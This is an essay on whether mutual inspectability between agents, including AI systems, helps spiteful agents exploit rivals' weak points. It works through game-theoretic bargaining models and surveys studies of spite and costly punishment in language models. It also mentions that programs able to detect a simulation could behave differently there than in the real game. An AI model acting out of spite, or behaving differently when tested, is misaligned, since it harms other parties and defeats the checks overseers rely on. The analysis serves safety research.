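# Does mutual inspectability show spiteful agents where their targets are weakest?

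## What inspectability and spite are, and why readable agents might avoid conflict

Mutual inspectability means that agents can examine one another's policies, source code or internal workings before or during their dealings. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a state, a bidding program or an AI system. People and states can inspect one another only a little, through interviews, spies and treaty inspectors, but the owner of a program can hand over a complete copy of whatever produces its behaviour. Game theorists have studied what happens when players can read each other since the 1980s. Many of their results are encouraging, because agents that can check promises can keep agreements that would otherwise fail.

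That answer mostly assumes agents that care only about their own payoffs. An agent may also be spiteful, which means that it values another's losses for their own sake. A spiteful agent could use the same view of a rival's workings to find the rival's weak points, where an attacker can do a lot of damage while losing little itself.

### What one agent can read in another

A policy, the rule (possibly random) by which an agent chooses its actions, reveals the least to a reader. For example, someone who reads a shop's refund policy learns what the shop will do with a late return, but not how its staff or tills work. Source code reveals more, because a reader can trace every condition in it, including those the programmer never expected anyone to trigger. An agent's internals include its code, its memory, its intermediate computations and, for a neural network, its weights, the learned numbers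 that determine its output. Instead of reading, an inspector can also run a copy of the agent in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and try one input after another without the original learning of the attempts.

How much an inspector learns depends on what it is reading. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The models had to predict from the code alone whether a program would cooperate for ten consecutive rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84%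 of the time after they scrambled nearly every name in the code. Accuracy was lower on programs that make random choices. The programs were short and written by people, and the models date from 2025, so these figures are probably a lower bound for current systems reading similar code. They are weak evidence about neural networks, whose weights Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe as opaque. Someone with a complete file of weights may still understand very little of it, so running a copy of such an agent is often more practical than reading it.

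### Why agents fight at a loss

The case for openness starts from the puzzle of why states fight wars instead of settling. Fearon (1995) pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that war destroys things, so two states that could foresee its outcome would both gain by agreeing to that outcome without fighting.

Fearon's example is a dispute over $100. Either side can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. In general, let *p* be the probability that side A wins, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs of fighting, as fractions of the prize. If both sides are risk-neutral, both prefer peace at any division that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width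 of this settlement range is the sum of the two costs, so a division that both prefer to war exists whenever fighting costs anything. Fearon sets aside one exception in a single clause, for states that enjoy fighting "for its own sake, as a consumption good".

He finds two main reasons why rational states miss the range. (He also considers issues that nobody can divide, such as who sits on a throne, but doubts that they matter much, and Powell (2006) argues that they are really a commitment problem.)

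One reason is private information. If each side in the $100 dispute felt sure of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split could satisfy both. Talking does not help much, because a state gains by overstating its strength and its rival knows this. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if his side attacked at once. The Japanese knew more about both armies, but they could not usefully share this knowledge, because the Russians had no reason to believe them and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia stop it.

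Inspection deals with the disbelief, because a state that could look directly at its rival's forces and plans would not need to take anyone's word. But it doesn't remove Japan's other difficulty, which was that Russia could have used the same facts that would have persuaded it. Disclosure was dangerous in 1904 even though neither side was spiteful.

The other reason is that states often cannot bind themselves. Suppose one state will be much stronger next year. It would like to promise not to press its advantage, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it is strong, and its rival may prefer to fight now. This can happen even when both sides have exactly the same information. Unlike states, readable agents can make such a promise binding by including it in the policy that the other side reads, provided that this is the policy that later runs. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay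 by Clifton for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between advanced AI systems, describes how this might work. Each system could copy itself and let the other side examine the copies until it is satisfied about what commitments they contain. The two could also build a successor together whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If full disclosure would expose a vulnerability, the copies could inspect each other and report only what the bargain needs.

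### A program that cooperates with its own copy

Game theory has an exact version of the readable promise. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma submit a program instead of a move. A computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's text. A player can then submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

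Each player gets *a* if both cooperate and *d* if both defect, where *a* is greater than *d*. If both players submit the rule, the texts match and each gets *a*. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the remaining copy of the rule defects, so the deviator gets at most *d*. Neither player gains by changing programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Cooperation needs neither outside enforcement nor a second round in which to retaliate. The idea predates the name, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to a 1984 paper by McAfee.

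Tennenholtz then extends the result to any game. Programs of this type can support every achievable outcome that gives each player at least the payoff it could secure if all the others worked to hold it down. Each program contains a punishment strategy for every other player, which holds that player to this minimum if its program deviates. In equilibrium nobody deviates, so the punishment never runs.

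A test for identical text is brittle, because two agents that follow the same rule will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python (*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, 2016). Later designs replace the comparison with simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses one in which a program cooperates with a small probability and otherwise runs its opponent and copies what it does. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that ends when one cooperates without running the other. The method also works on opponents whose code is hard to interpret.

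Readable agents can still come into conflict if they commit themselves before they know what others have committed to. Clifton argues that no amount of disclosure fully removes the risk that those commitments clash. He also warns that partial progress could make matters worse, since an agent whose threats are more credible may threaten more often, and he reports that unpublished modelling at the Center supports this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) seems to reflect the same tension, since its research directions on commitment include limits on the power to commit as well as mutual simulation and transparency.

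### Spite as a matter of degree

The simplest way to write down spite is as an agent that maximises

*own payoff − λ × the other's payoff.*

The spite weight λ (lambda) is how much of its own payoff an agent would give up to reduce the other's by one unit. At λ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at λ = 1 it cares only about the gap between the two payoffs. As λ grows without limit, its own payoff stops mattering to it.

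In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose from menus of options that allot points to themselves and to a peer. The last column illustrates the number by applying the formula to one of these menus.

| Option | Own points | Peer's points | Best choice when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | below 1/6 |
| B | 4 | 1 | between 1/6 and 2/3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | between 2/3 and 3/4 |
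| D | −1 | −6 | above 3/4 |

Moving from A to B means giving up one point to take six from the peer, so even mild spite is enough to motivate it. Later steps do less damage per point given up. Of the eight models in the study, some gave up points to cut a peer's advantage and others took the most they could get. However, λ can't be inferred directly from these choices, because the prompts described an evaluation and told the model whether it was ahead or behind. A model could reasonably have taken winning to be its task.

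The formula has one fixed λ, but real spite may vary with the target and the circumstances. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, also written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton count an agent as spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate others' preferences under at least some conditions. Their examples include generalized spite (aimed at other agents as such), vengefulness (aimed at those who seem to have done wrong) and group-specific spite (aimed at members of some group). So λ may be zero unless the agent has been insulted or the target belongs to a particular group. They note that unconditional spite is rare in humans, while the desire to punish wrongdoers is very common.

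Language models have shown behaviour that resembles some of these forms. *Outraged AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an observer watches someone divide 30 points unfairly and can wipe out the divider's earnings for a fee of between 0 and 9 of its own 10 points. Varying the fee shows how much an observer will give up to punish, although it might pay to uphold a norm rather than to see the divider suffer. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents playing a game of contributions to a common fund used a costly sanction against the most conspicuous contributors. They did so from the first round, before anyone had sanctioned them, and the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with what it dealt out in the next, which rules out revenge as the main explanation. The behaviour could be generalized spite, but it is weak evidence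 of a settled preference because the agents seem to have punished by reflex, without regard to history.

Macé and colleagues suggest four ways in which training might produce genuine spite. Spite can work as a commitment device, because opponents give way more readily when they believe an agent will accept heavy losses to hurt them. It can also be rewarded directly, as when developers keep whichever agent scores highest relative to its rivals, so that hurting a rival helps as much as improving. A system may learn it from human examples of pointless retaliation. Finally, spite may result from poor generalisation. If a harsh punishment deters so well that no agent ever has to carry it out in training, training never corrects its harshness. The first route may depend on observability, because in the evolutionary models that Macé and colleagues cite, selection does not favour such preferences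 when other agents cannot observe them. Mutual inspection would make them observable, and so might help produce spiteful agents that later exploit it.

Clifton considers agents that lose nothing from conflict, including a purely spiteful agent that acts as though its goal were to minimise another's payoff. He calls such cases "prima facie quite unlikely" and treats them as the far end of a spectrum. Nearer the middle, spite offsets part of what the agent loses in a conflict, which shrinks the range of settlements it prefers to fighting.

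### The worry, stated as two claims

Suppose that an attack costs the attacker *c*, counting any retaliation and lost trade, and costs the target *d*. A spiteful agent values the damage at λ*d*, so with nothing else to gain it attacks when *c*/*d* is less than λ. The ratio *c*/*d* is the price of harm, and a weak point is a place where that price is low. The worry about inspectability then comes down to two claims:

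- Inspection lowers the price of harm. An agent that has read its target's internals, or practised on a copy, can find cheaper attacks than it could have found from outside.
- Some agents would buy harm at the lower price. They have a λ that is too small to justify an attack made blind and large enough to justify an informed one.

Suppose the cheapest blind attack costs 50 cents for each dollar of damage, and inspection reveals one that costs 5 cents. Agents with λ below 0.05 leave the target alone in either case, and agents with λ above 0.5 attack in either case. Those in between attack only if they can inspect the target. The improbability of pure spite is therefore only somewhat reassuring, because even a slightly spiteful agent will attack if inspection makes harm cheap enough.

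Either claim could be false. Inspection might reveal only weak points that an outsider could have found without it, or the target's owner might find and repair a weak point first. The agents that get access might all have a λ so close to zero that they would not accept any realistic loss to harm a target. Because inspection is mutual, the target may also see the other agent's spite in time to refuse to deal with it, if the two sides do not become inspectable at the same moment.

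Much of the harm that agents do to one another has nothing to do with λ. If Russia had learned Japan's plans in 1904, it would have used them to win. The punishments in Tennenholtz's programs exist to keep everyone cooperating. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some of their language-model agents to maximise their score, using deception where it helped. Those agents wrote the most attempts at exploitation into their programs, but they did so to gain points. Cases like these show what an attacker can do with knowledge of its target, so they are evidence about how much it must give up to cause harm. They are not evidence that anyone would accept a loss to cause damage that brings no other return.

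The two motives also call for different remedies. An agent that harms for gain will stop if the gain disappears or if it is offered more than the gain is worth. An agent that values harm for its own sake must also be compensated for the lost pleasure, and it will go on attacking where there is nothing to win. It is hard to test for spite by removing the gain and seeing whether the attacks continue, because a reputation for hitting back is itself a gain. Macé and colleagues list what would count as strong evidence of spite among the open problems.

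## A numerical example of bargaining with a spiteful rival

An agent that can only attack its target or leave it alone needs to know only how much it must give up to do harm. Rivals with something to divide can also make a deal, and even a spiteful agent may prefer a deal to a fight, because its rival loses whatever share it takes. The invented example below uses Fearon's model of war to work out when a spiteful agent prefers a deal and how inspection changes the terms.

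A and B contest a prize worth 100. Each would win a war with probability one half, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10. If both are selfish, war is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each, so both accept any split that gives A 40 to 60 and B the rest.

### What a spiteful agent demands

Suppose that only A is spiteful, with λ = 1, so it cares only about the gap between its payoff and B's. That is a lot of spite, but some kinds of selection would favour it. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a model by Morgan and Steiglitz in which strategies spread according to how far they outscore their opponents, which ranks outcomes the same way an agent with λ = 1 would.

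War leaves each side with 40 on average, so the gap between them is zero. An even split also has a gap of zero, so A rejects any share below 50. B will still concede up to 60, so the two can agree on any share for A between 50 and 60.

If A inspects B and finds a way to make war cost B 50 instead of 10, war would leave A with 40 and B with nothing. A then needs at least 70 of the prize to match that gap of 40, and B would rather give up all 100 than fight.

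| A's spite weight | War's cost to B | Shares for A that both accept | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 to 60 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 to 60 | 10 |
| 0 | 50 | 40 to 100 | 60 |
| 1 | 50 | 70 to 100 | 30 |

A and B still keep the peace after the inspection, but B gets a worse deal. A selfish A could also use the discovery to ask for more, but it would still settle for 40 if B bargained well, whereas the spiteful A won't accept less than 70.

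If A can do enough damage, even the whole prize won't buy it off. Suppose λ = 1 and war costs B an amount *D*. War then gives A a gap of 40 − (50 − *D*) = *D* − 10, while the whole prize gives it a gap of 100, so A prefers war even to total surrender when *D* is above 110. For other values of λ the limit is 50 + 60/λ, which is 170 at λ = 0.5 and 650 at λ = 0.1. B might still have other things to offer. Fearon points out that states can pay each other or link one dispute to another. With λ = 1 and *D* = 130, for example, A would accept the prize plus 10, and B would pay up to 80 on top of the prize.

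### The width of the settlement range

To get the general result, measure everything as a fraction of the prize. A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. A accepts a share *x* if

*x* − λ(1 − *x*) ≥ (*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>) − λ(1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>),

which rearranges to

*x* ≥ *p* − (*c*<sub>A</sub> − λ*c*<sub>B</sub>)/(1 + λ).

A selfish B accepts any *x* up to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Subtracting one limit from the other gives the width of the range with one spiteful side:

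**(*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>)/(1 + λ).**

This shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, because war destroys things that B could have handed over, and A would rather have them than see them destroyed.

If B is equally spiteful, its upper limit falls to *p* + (*c*<sub>B</sub> − λ*c*<sub>A</sub>)/(1 + λ), and the width becomes

**(*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>)(1 − λ)/(1 + λ).**

At λ = 1 this is zero. Each side then values the other's loss as much as its own gain, so no outcome is better for both than any other. Above λ = 1, every possible division leaves at least one side preferring war. If the sides' spite weights differ, the range closes when the product of the weights reaches 1, for instance at 2 and 0.5. Klumpp and Mialon (2013), in *On Hatred*, derive an equivalent condition for a game to become zero-sum. (Their weights add up to one, so their λ/(1 − λ) is the λ used here.)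 They also show that any two-player game becomes zero-sum if even one player cares only about the other's loss.

Each extra unit of damage that A can do raises A's minimum by λ/(1 + λ), which is less than one, and B's maximum by a full unit. When only A is spiteful, discovering a weak point in B therefore widens the range of deals both sides would accept, and B suffers through worse terms rather than war.

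How much worse depends on where in the range they settle. Guha (2016), in *Malice in the Rubinstein bargaining game*, studies two players who take turns proposing how to split a prize that loses value with every round of delay. One of them also gets a bonus in each round in which the other receives nothing. Suppose the prize keeps 90% of its value from one round to the next. The player who moves second gets about 47% of it without malice, but about 74% with a bonus worth 5% of the prize per round, because the bonus makes up for part of what that player loses by waiting. The result holds only while the bonus is below 10%, because above that, endless delay would be worth more to the malicious player than the entire prize.

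The main weakness of these formulas is that they assume A finds a loss to B equally satisfying however it comes about. A real opponent may object to making a deal at all. Sticher, in *Negotiating Peace with Your Enemy*, models parties that want to avoid rewarding their enemy through concessions, and Lehmann, in *Fairness preferences as a cause of inefficient war*, models a leader whose voters include some who want an attacker hunted down rather than bought off. A simple way to include this aversion is to subtract a fixed amount *r* from A's payoff for any settlement. The range disappears once *r* exceeds *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, or 20 in the original example, whatever the value of λ. So an agent with little spite but a strong aversion to compromise could be harder to settle with than one with λ = 1.

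### When B does not know what A has found

The deal at 70 or more also requires B to know it is vulnerable. Suppose A has found the weak point, but B still believes it would lose 10 in a war. B will concede at most 60 and A wants at least 70, so they fight, although both would have preferred any deal giving A between 70 and 100. The same thing happens whenever A's λ is above 0.5.

A could avoid this by explaining what it has found, but B might then repair it. Japan was in a similar position in 1904, when it couldn't explain its strength to Russia without reducing it.

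B must also know λ. If it takes A for a selfish agent, it might offer 45, which a selfish A would accept but an A with λ = 1 would refuse. War leaves B with 40, while a settlement at 55 would have left it with 45. Both agents benefit if B knows that A is spiteful, since B avoids war and A gets a larger share than a selfish agent would have had to accept. Macé and colleagues mention this as a possible drawback of making AI systems less spiteful, because rivals may offer worse deals to a system that seems less willing to fight. They expect the effect to be small, partly because rivals may be unable to observe what shapes a system's preferences, but mutual inspection would weaken that reason.

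All of this assumes that both sides keep to the settlement, which they may not. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In his model, two selfish states can keep a peace that nobody enforces only if the advantage of striking first is smaller than their combined costs of war. In the original example, this means that striking first, rather than being struck first, must raise A's chance of winning by less than 20 percentage points. If A has λ = 1, the limit falls to 10 points. Suppose A would win 57% of the time by striking first and 43% of the time if B struck first. With this 14-point difference, two selfish agents could stay at peace, but a selfish B and an A with λ = 1 could not.

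Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. He thinks they more often narrow the bargaining range, which makes other problems worse. Powell attributes several failures of this type to large, rapid shifts in power. Inspection could cause such a shift if A learned within minutes how to disable B.

### Ten sites and a map

Suppose now that no settlement would hold, so A just decides whether to strike. B has ten sites, one of which is its weak point. B loses 10 if A strikes the weak point and 1 if A strikes any other site. A loses 1 by striking and gains nothing except the damage to B. A can strike only once.

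Without a map of the sites, A has to choose at random. The expected damage is (10 + 9 × 1)/10 = 1.9, so a strike is worth its cost only if 1.9λ > 1, that is, if λ exceeds about 0.53. With the map, A can be sure of hitting the weak point, so λ only has to exceed 0.1.

The map therefore changes A's decision only if λ is between 0.1 and 0.53. If λ is higher, A strikes with or without the map, but the map raises the expected damage from 1.9 to 10. These thresholds rest on the assumption that A weighs the harm it causes against what it gives up to cause it, as many people seem to do in experiments that let them pay to destroy one another's earnings.

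The width of the band depends on how uneven B's sites are. The blind threshold is the cost of a strike divided by the average damage, and the informed threshold is the same cost divided by the greatest damage. If a strike did 1.9 in damage at every site, the map would be useless to A. An incomplete map has an intermediate effect. If A can narrow the weak point down to five sites, the expected damage is 2.8 and the threshold is 0.36. With two sites, the threshold falls to 0.18. Partial opacity would therefore protect B more when more sites still look alike to A.

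The case for secrecy is weaker if A can strike repeatedly and see the result each time. On average, a blind attacker then needs 5.5 strikes to find the weak point and does 14.5 of damage in total. It will start searching if λ exceeds 5.5/14.5, or about 0.38. An informed attacker with λ between 0.38 and 1 would hit the weak point and stop, because no other site is worth a strike. Hiding the map from such an agent therefore raises B's expected loss from 10 to 14.5. This assumes B does nothing during the search, but most targets would respond after the first strike.

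### Whether B's view of A cancels the advantage

One could reply that while A reads B's sites, B reads A's λ and can act on what it finds.

If B sees that λ is 0.3, it can prevent an attack by refusing to let A inspect the sites, because an agent with λ = 0.3 doesn't strike blind. At λ = 0.6, refusing only reduces the expected loss from 10 to 1.9. B may also give up whatever it hoped to gain from being inspected, unless it can prove the relevant facts about itself without revealing the list of sites.

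Where repair is possible, it works better than hiding. If B strengthens the weak point until a strike there does only 1 unit of damage, the same as a strike anywhere else, even a fully informed A will strike only if λ exceeds 1. A repaired B that hides nothing is therefore safer than an unrepaired B that hides everything, which a blind A will strike once λ exceeds 0.53.

B's remaining option is to threaten retaliation. At λ = 0.3, A loses 1 by striking the weak point but gains 0.3 × 10 = 3 in satisfaction, so B must threaten a penalty of more than 2. In general, the penalty must exceed 10λ − 1. Klumpp and Mialon derive the same rule for any two-player conflict, in which the penalty must cover both the attacker's own gain and the value it places on the harm. As the attacker comes to care only about the harm, the necessary penalty grows without limit.

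Retaliation is even less effective if it also hurts B, because A enjoys B's losses. Suppose that B loses half a unit for each unit of penalty it inflicts. The penalty needed to deter an agent with λ = 0.3 then rises from 2 to about 2.35. If B loses as much as A does, no penalty will deter an agent with λ = 1.

Klumpp and Mialon suggest compensating the victim instead. A spiteful agent has less reason to attack someone whose losses will be made good, and it has less reason still if it must pay the compensation itself. Applied to the ten sites, their approach gives these minimum amounts:

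| λ | Penalty on A | Payment to B by a third party | Payment from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 29 | 9.7 | 7.3 |

A payment of 10 from A to B is enough at any λ, because it leaves B with no loss for A to enjoy. Klumpp and Mialon use this argument to support civil damages for victims of hate crimes, but they doubt that compensation is feasible in national security. Compensation might be easier to arrange between software agents. Before the inspection, A could place a deposit with a neutral party, who would give it to B if A attacked. B wouldn't need to know λ, as long as the deposit covered the greatest damage A could do.

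Inspecting A might also lead B to attack first. Klumpp and Mialon argue that the turn in US strategy towards pre-emption after the attacks of September 11, 2001 fits a belief that penalties could not deter the enemy. They are interpreting official documents and don't show that pre-emption worked, but their argument suggests one way that exposing spite could start a conflict. B's response may depend on its strength. In their model of a contest, where each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, a stronger player fights harder against a more hateful opponent and a weaker player fights less, so a weak B that sees A's spite may give way.

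### When B learns too late

These defences require B to read λ, which may be harder than finding a weak point. Asking the agent is unlikely to be enough. Ramamoorthy and colleagues found that language models mostly denied envious behaviour when questioned directly, yet several changed their choices once the researchers introduced quiet competition or uneven credit. Estimating preferences from choices is more promising, but a method can only estimate the preferences its model allows. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) limits an agent's concern for its partner's payoff to between 0 and 1, so it can't be negative. A separate weight represents how the agent feels about inequality. A spiteful agent would seem to like inequality when ahead and dislike it when behind, and a single fixed weight can't represent both.

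B may also read λ correctly and still be wrong about what A will do, for instance if A is vengeful and nobody has wronged it yet.

Even a perfect reading of A is useless to B if it comes after the damage. If A gets a complete copy of B before B has finished examining A, B can no longer refuse access. Repair can still help, but only if B finds and fixes the weak point before A strikes. If A searched a copy of B in a sandbox, B won't know which site A has chosen to attack, and might not know that it has a weak point. If B believes that it would lose at most 1 from any strike, it will conclude that an agent with λ = 0.3 needs no deterring and will make no threat.

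A threat of retaliation can work without any repair, but only if A knows about it before striking and B can still carry it out afterwards. As with Fearon's gunslingers, a strike that eliminates B also eliminates the retaliation. Klumpp and Mialon note that hate is usually private information that people reveal through their actions, and they suggest studying conflicts in which the side that conceals its hate moves first. In that case, B learns that A is spiteful from the strike itself.

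## Disclosing military strength without disclosing a secret technology

A target may learn that its attacker is spiteful only after revealing where it is weakest. To avoid this, it could reveal nothing until the other side has bound itself not to misuse the information. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of essays on conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) describe a state whose private information is a pair (θ, v). The first part, θ (theta), measures the state's military strength and determines its chance *p*(θ) of winning a war. The second, v, describes a secret military technology that an enemy could use against it.

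The state wants its rival to know θ, so that the rival offers enough, but it does not want the rival to know v. If an inspection would expose both, the state may prefer to admit no inspectors.

Clifton proposes conditional disclosure, in which the state reveals (θ, v) only if its rival commits not to use v to harm it. The two then replace the war with a lottery that the state wins with probability *p*(θ). Each side has the same chance of the prize as in a war but avoids the losses from fighting. The deal must also bind the loser, who would otherwise have no reason to give up the prize.

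### Why a strong state stays silent

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) changes v to the location of a weak point. In this version, country A makes country B a single offer for a disputed territory, and they go to war if B refuses. In an example with invented numbers, the territory is worth 100, and each side loses 10 if they fight, whoever wins. B wins a war 40% of the time if its army is weak and 70% of the time if it is strong. A thinks B's army is equally likely to be weak or strong.

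A weak B expects 30 from war and a strong B expects 60. If A offers 60, B accepts in either case and A keeps 40. If A offers 30, a weak B accepts, which leaves A with 70, but a strong B fights, which leaves A with 20. The low offer is worth 45 to A on average, so A makes it, and the two fight whenever B is strong. An earlier workshop version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), gives the general condition. A makes the low offer if it puts the probability of a strong B below

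(*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub>)/(*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub> + *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>),

where *p*<sub>S</sub> and *p*<sub>W</sub> are a strong and a weak B's chances of winning. Here the limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

B could prevent the war by letting A's inspectors assess B's army, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. If A strikes the right site, A gains 5 and B loses 20. If A strikes the wrong one, A loses 20 and B loses nothing. If A is selfish, it won't guess, because it would lose 7.5 on average, but it will strike once it knows the site.

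| What a strong B does | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent and fights | 20 | 60 |
| Discloses everything, accepts 60, and suffers the strike | 45 | 40 |
| Discloses under the conditional deal | 30 | 70 |

B therefore stays silent, although its silence leads to war. In the conditional deal, A commits to a lottery that B has a 70% chance of winning and to leaving the weak point alone. This deal gives each side 10 more than fighting does. A loses nothing by being willing to make it, because A can still offer 30 to any B that does not disclose.

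Announcing its strength would not persuade A, but if B could prove its strength without revealing the secret technology, it would not need A's commitment. A strong B would then disclose unconditionally, and A would take silence as a sign of weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton suspect that advanced AI systems may be unable to disclose one without the other, for example if disclosure means handing over all the parameters of a neural network that has no cleanly separated modules.

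### The commitment game and its folk theorem

DiGiovanni and Clifton generalise the deal to what they call a commitment game. In the underlying game, each player has a private type and knows only the odds of the other players' types. Instead of choosing a move, each player submits a commitment device, which determines the player's move and which other players learn its type, based on the devices the others submit. Devices can also depend on a shared random signal, which makes lotteries possible. A player can withhold its type but cannot disclose a false one.

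A folk theorem describes all the outcomes that players can sustain in equilibrium. In a commitment game these are the outcomes that satisfy two conditions:

- The payoffs are feasible, meaning that some combination of moves, possibly random, produces them.
- The payoffs are interim individually rational. Each player, knowing its own type but not the others', expects at least what it could secure if the others shared their information among themselves and worked to hold it down.

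An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. Every efficient outcome that gives each player its minimum can therefore occur in equilibrium, but so can many inefficient ones, and the theorem does not predict which outcome the players will reach.

An earlier theorem by Forges (2013) covers players who can commit but cannot prove their types. It also requires incentive compatibility, meaning that no player would gain by lying about its type. The 70% lottery fails this condition because a weak B would claim to be strong. Verified disclosure makes the condition unnecessary.

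The proof works much like Tennenholtz's programs. Each device checks whether the others are the ones the agreement calls for. If they are, it discloses its type and plays its part. If one player has submitted something else, the remaining devices share their types with each other, withhold them from the deviator and punish it. They withhold their types because a deviator that knew them might find a way around the punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton contrast this with Peters and Szentes's devices, which disclose unconditionally and so leave the punisher open to exploitation.

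Conditional disclosure can also help when nobody has a weak point to hide. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider two firms that bid for a good and both pay their bids, win or lose. Each firm's value for the good is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, and a firm with a value of 0.8 expects a profit of 0.32. If both disclosed and the firm with the lower value committed to bid nothing, the other could win with a tiny bid, and a firm with a value of 0.8 would expect a profit of almost 0.64.

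### A program that discloses if its opponent does

Devices that recognise each other by identity are as brittle as Tennenholtz's test for identical text, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a program that judges its opponent by its behaviour. It extends the simulating program described earlier, which cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε.

The new program has to decide both whether to disclose and how to act. Against one opponent, it usually works as follows:

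1. It simulates the opponent's disclosure decision and punishes if the opponent would withhold its type.
2. If the opponent would disclose, it simulates the opponent's move. It plays its own part of the agreement if the opponent would do the same, and punishes otherwise.
3. It discloses its own type if the simulated opponent both discloses and plays its part.

Each simulated program runs further simulations, so the chain needs a stopping rule. At every level, all programs read the same random number, and when it falls below ε they disclose or cooperate without checking further. Two such draws in a row end the process. The programs have no access to their depth in the chain, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could disclose or cooperate there but not in the real game.

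The unconditional steps leave a little room for cheating. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that deviating gains a player at most *ū*((1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1), where *ū* is the largest payoff any player can get in the game. At ε = 1% this limit is about 2% of *ū*, but the simulation runs about 10,000 levels deep on average before two draws in a row fall below 1%. At ε = 10% it runs about 110 levels deep, but the limit rises to 23% of *ū*. This matters more with a spiteful opponent, because its largest payoff includes the satisfaction of doing the worst damage it can. If v would allow a catastrophe, ε has to be very small.

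According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, the programs must also observe each other's randomisation probabilities directly and can follow only a limited range of policies. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their framework as an idealised standard that no present institution or AI system meets. They also doubt that independently trained neural networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

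Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, consider it impractical to make agents reveal their source code. In their method, each agent announces only what it will do in the current situation, and the joint plan binds everyone if all agree to it. This exposes much less than source code would, but it does not address the problem of a rival with hidden strength, because all the agents observe the same state of the world.

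### Copies that inspect each other in a box

Sharing a program to prove a commitment can reveal the secret that the commitment was meant to protect. Once B shares its code, A may be able to read θ and v from it and disclose nothing in return. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that B might keep the code for its strategy separate from its private information. If that is impossible, A and B could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but cannot act on the outside world. The copies work out what the two devices would do and send back only the resulting moves and whatever the devices disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other side's device withholds, the box deletes its contents.

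In the war example, the copies could hold the lottery inside the box and report only the winner to the originals. A would never learn v, so B would not have to trust A's promise not to use it.

Existing hardware offers something similar. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that keeps a program's data secret while the program runs. It can also issue an attestation, which proves which program is running. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an inventor's and an investor's AI agents negotiate inside such environments. The investor's agent examines the invention there, and the system deletes everything if the agents reach no deal.

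Stephenson and colleagues allow for imperfect hardware security by dividing the secret among several providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to reconstruct it. Each colluder incurs a penalty *C* if the breach is detected. The secret is safe if its value is at most *k* × *C* multiplied by the odds of detection. Suppose that each provider's breach has a 50% chance of being detected. One provider can then safely hold a secret worth up to *C*. If three providers must collude, the odds that at least one breach is detected are 7 to 1, so the scheme can protect a secret worth up to 21*C*.

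Spite raises the value of the secret that such a scheme has to protect. If v would let A do 20 units of damage, a spiteful A would pay corrupt providers up to 20λ for it, plus anything it could gain for itself. A penalty based on the secret's market price would therefore be too low.

Agents must also be able to tell whether they are in such a box. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models answer a buyer's questions about an invention and scored their disclosure from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described an unprotected environment and 0.45 when it merely claimed that the environment was secure. A successful attestation raised the average only to 0.47, and three of the ten models disclosed less after seeing one. A failed attestation reduced disclosure in every model, to an average of 0.09.

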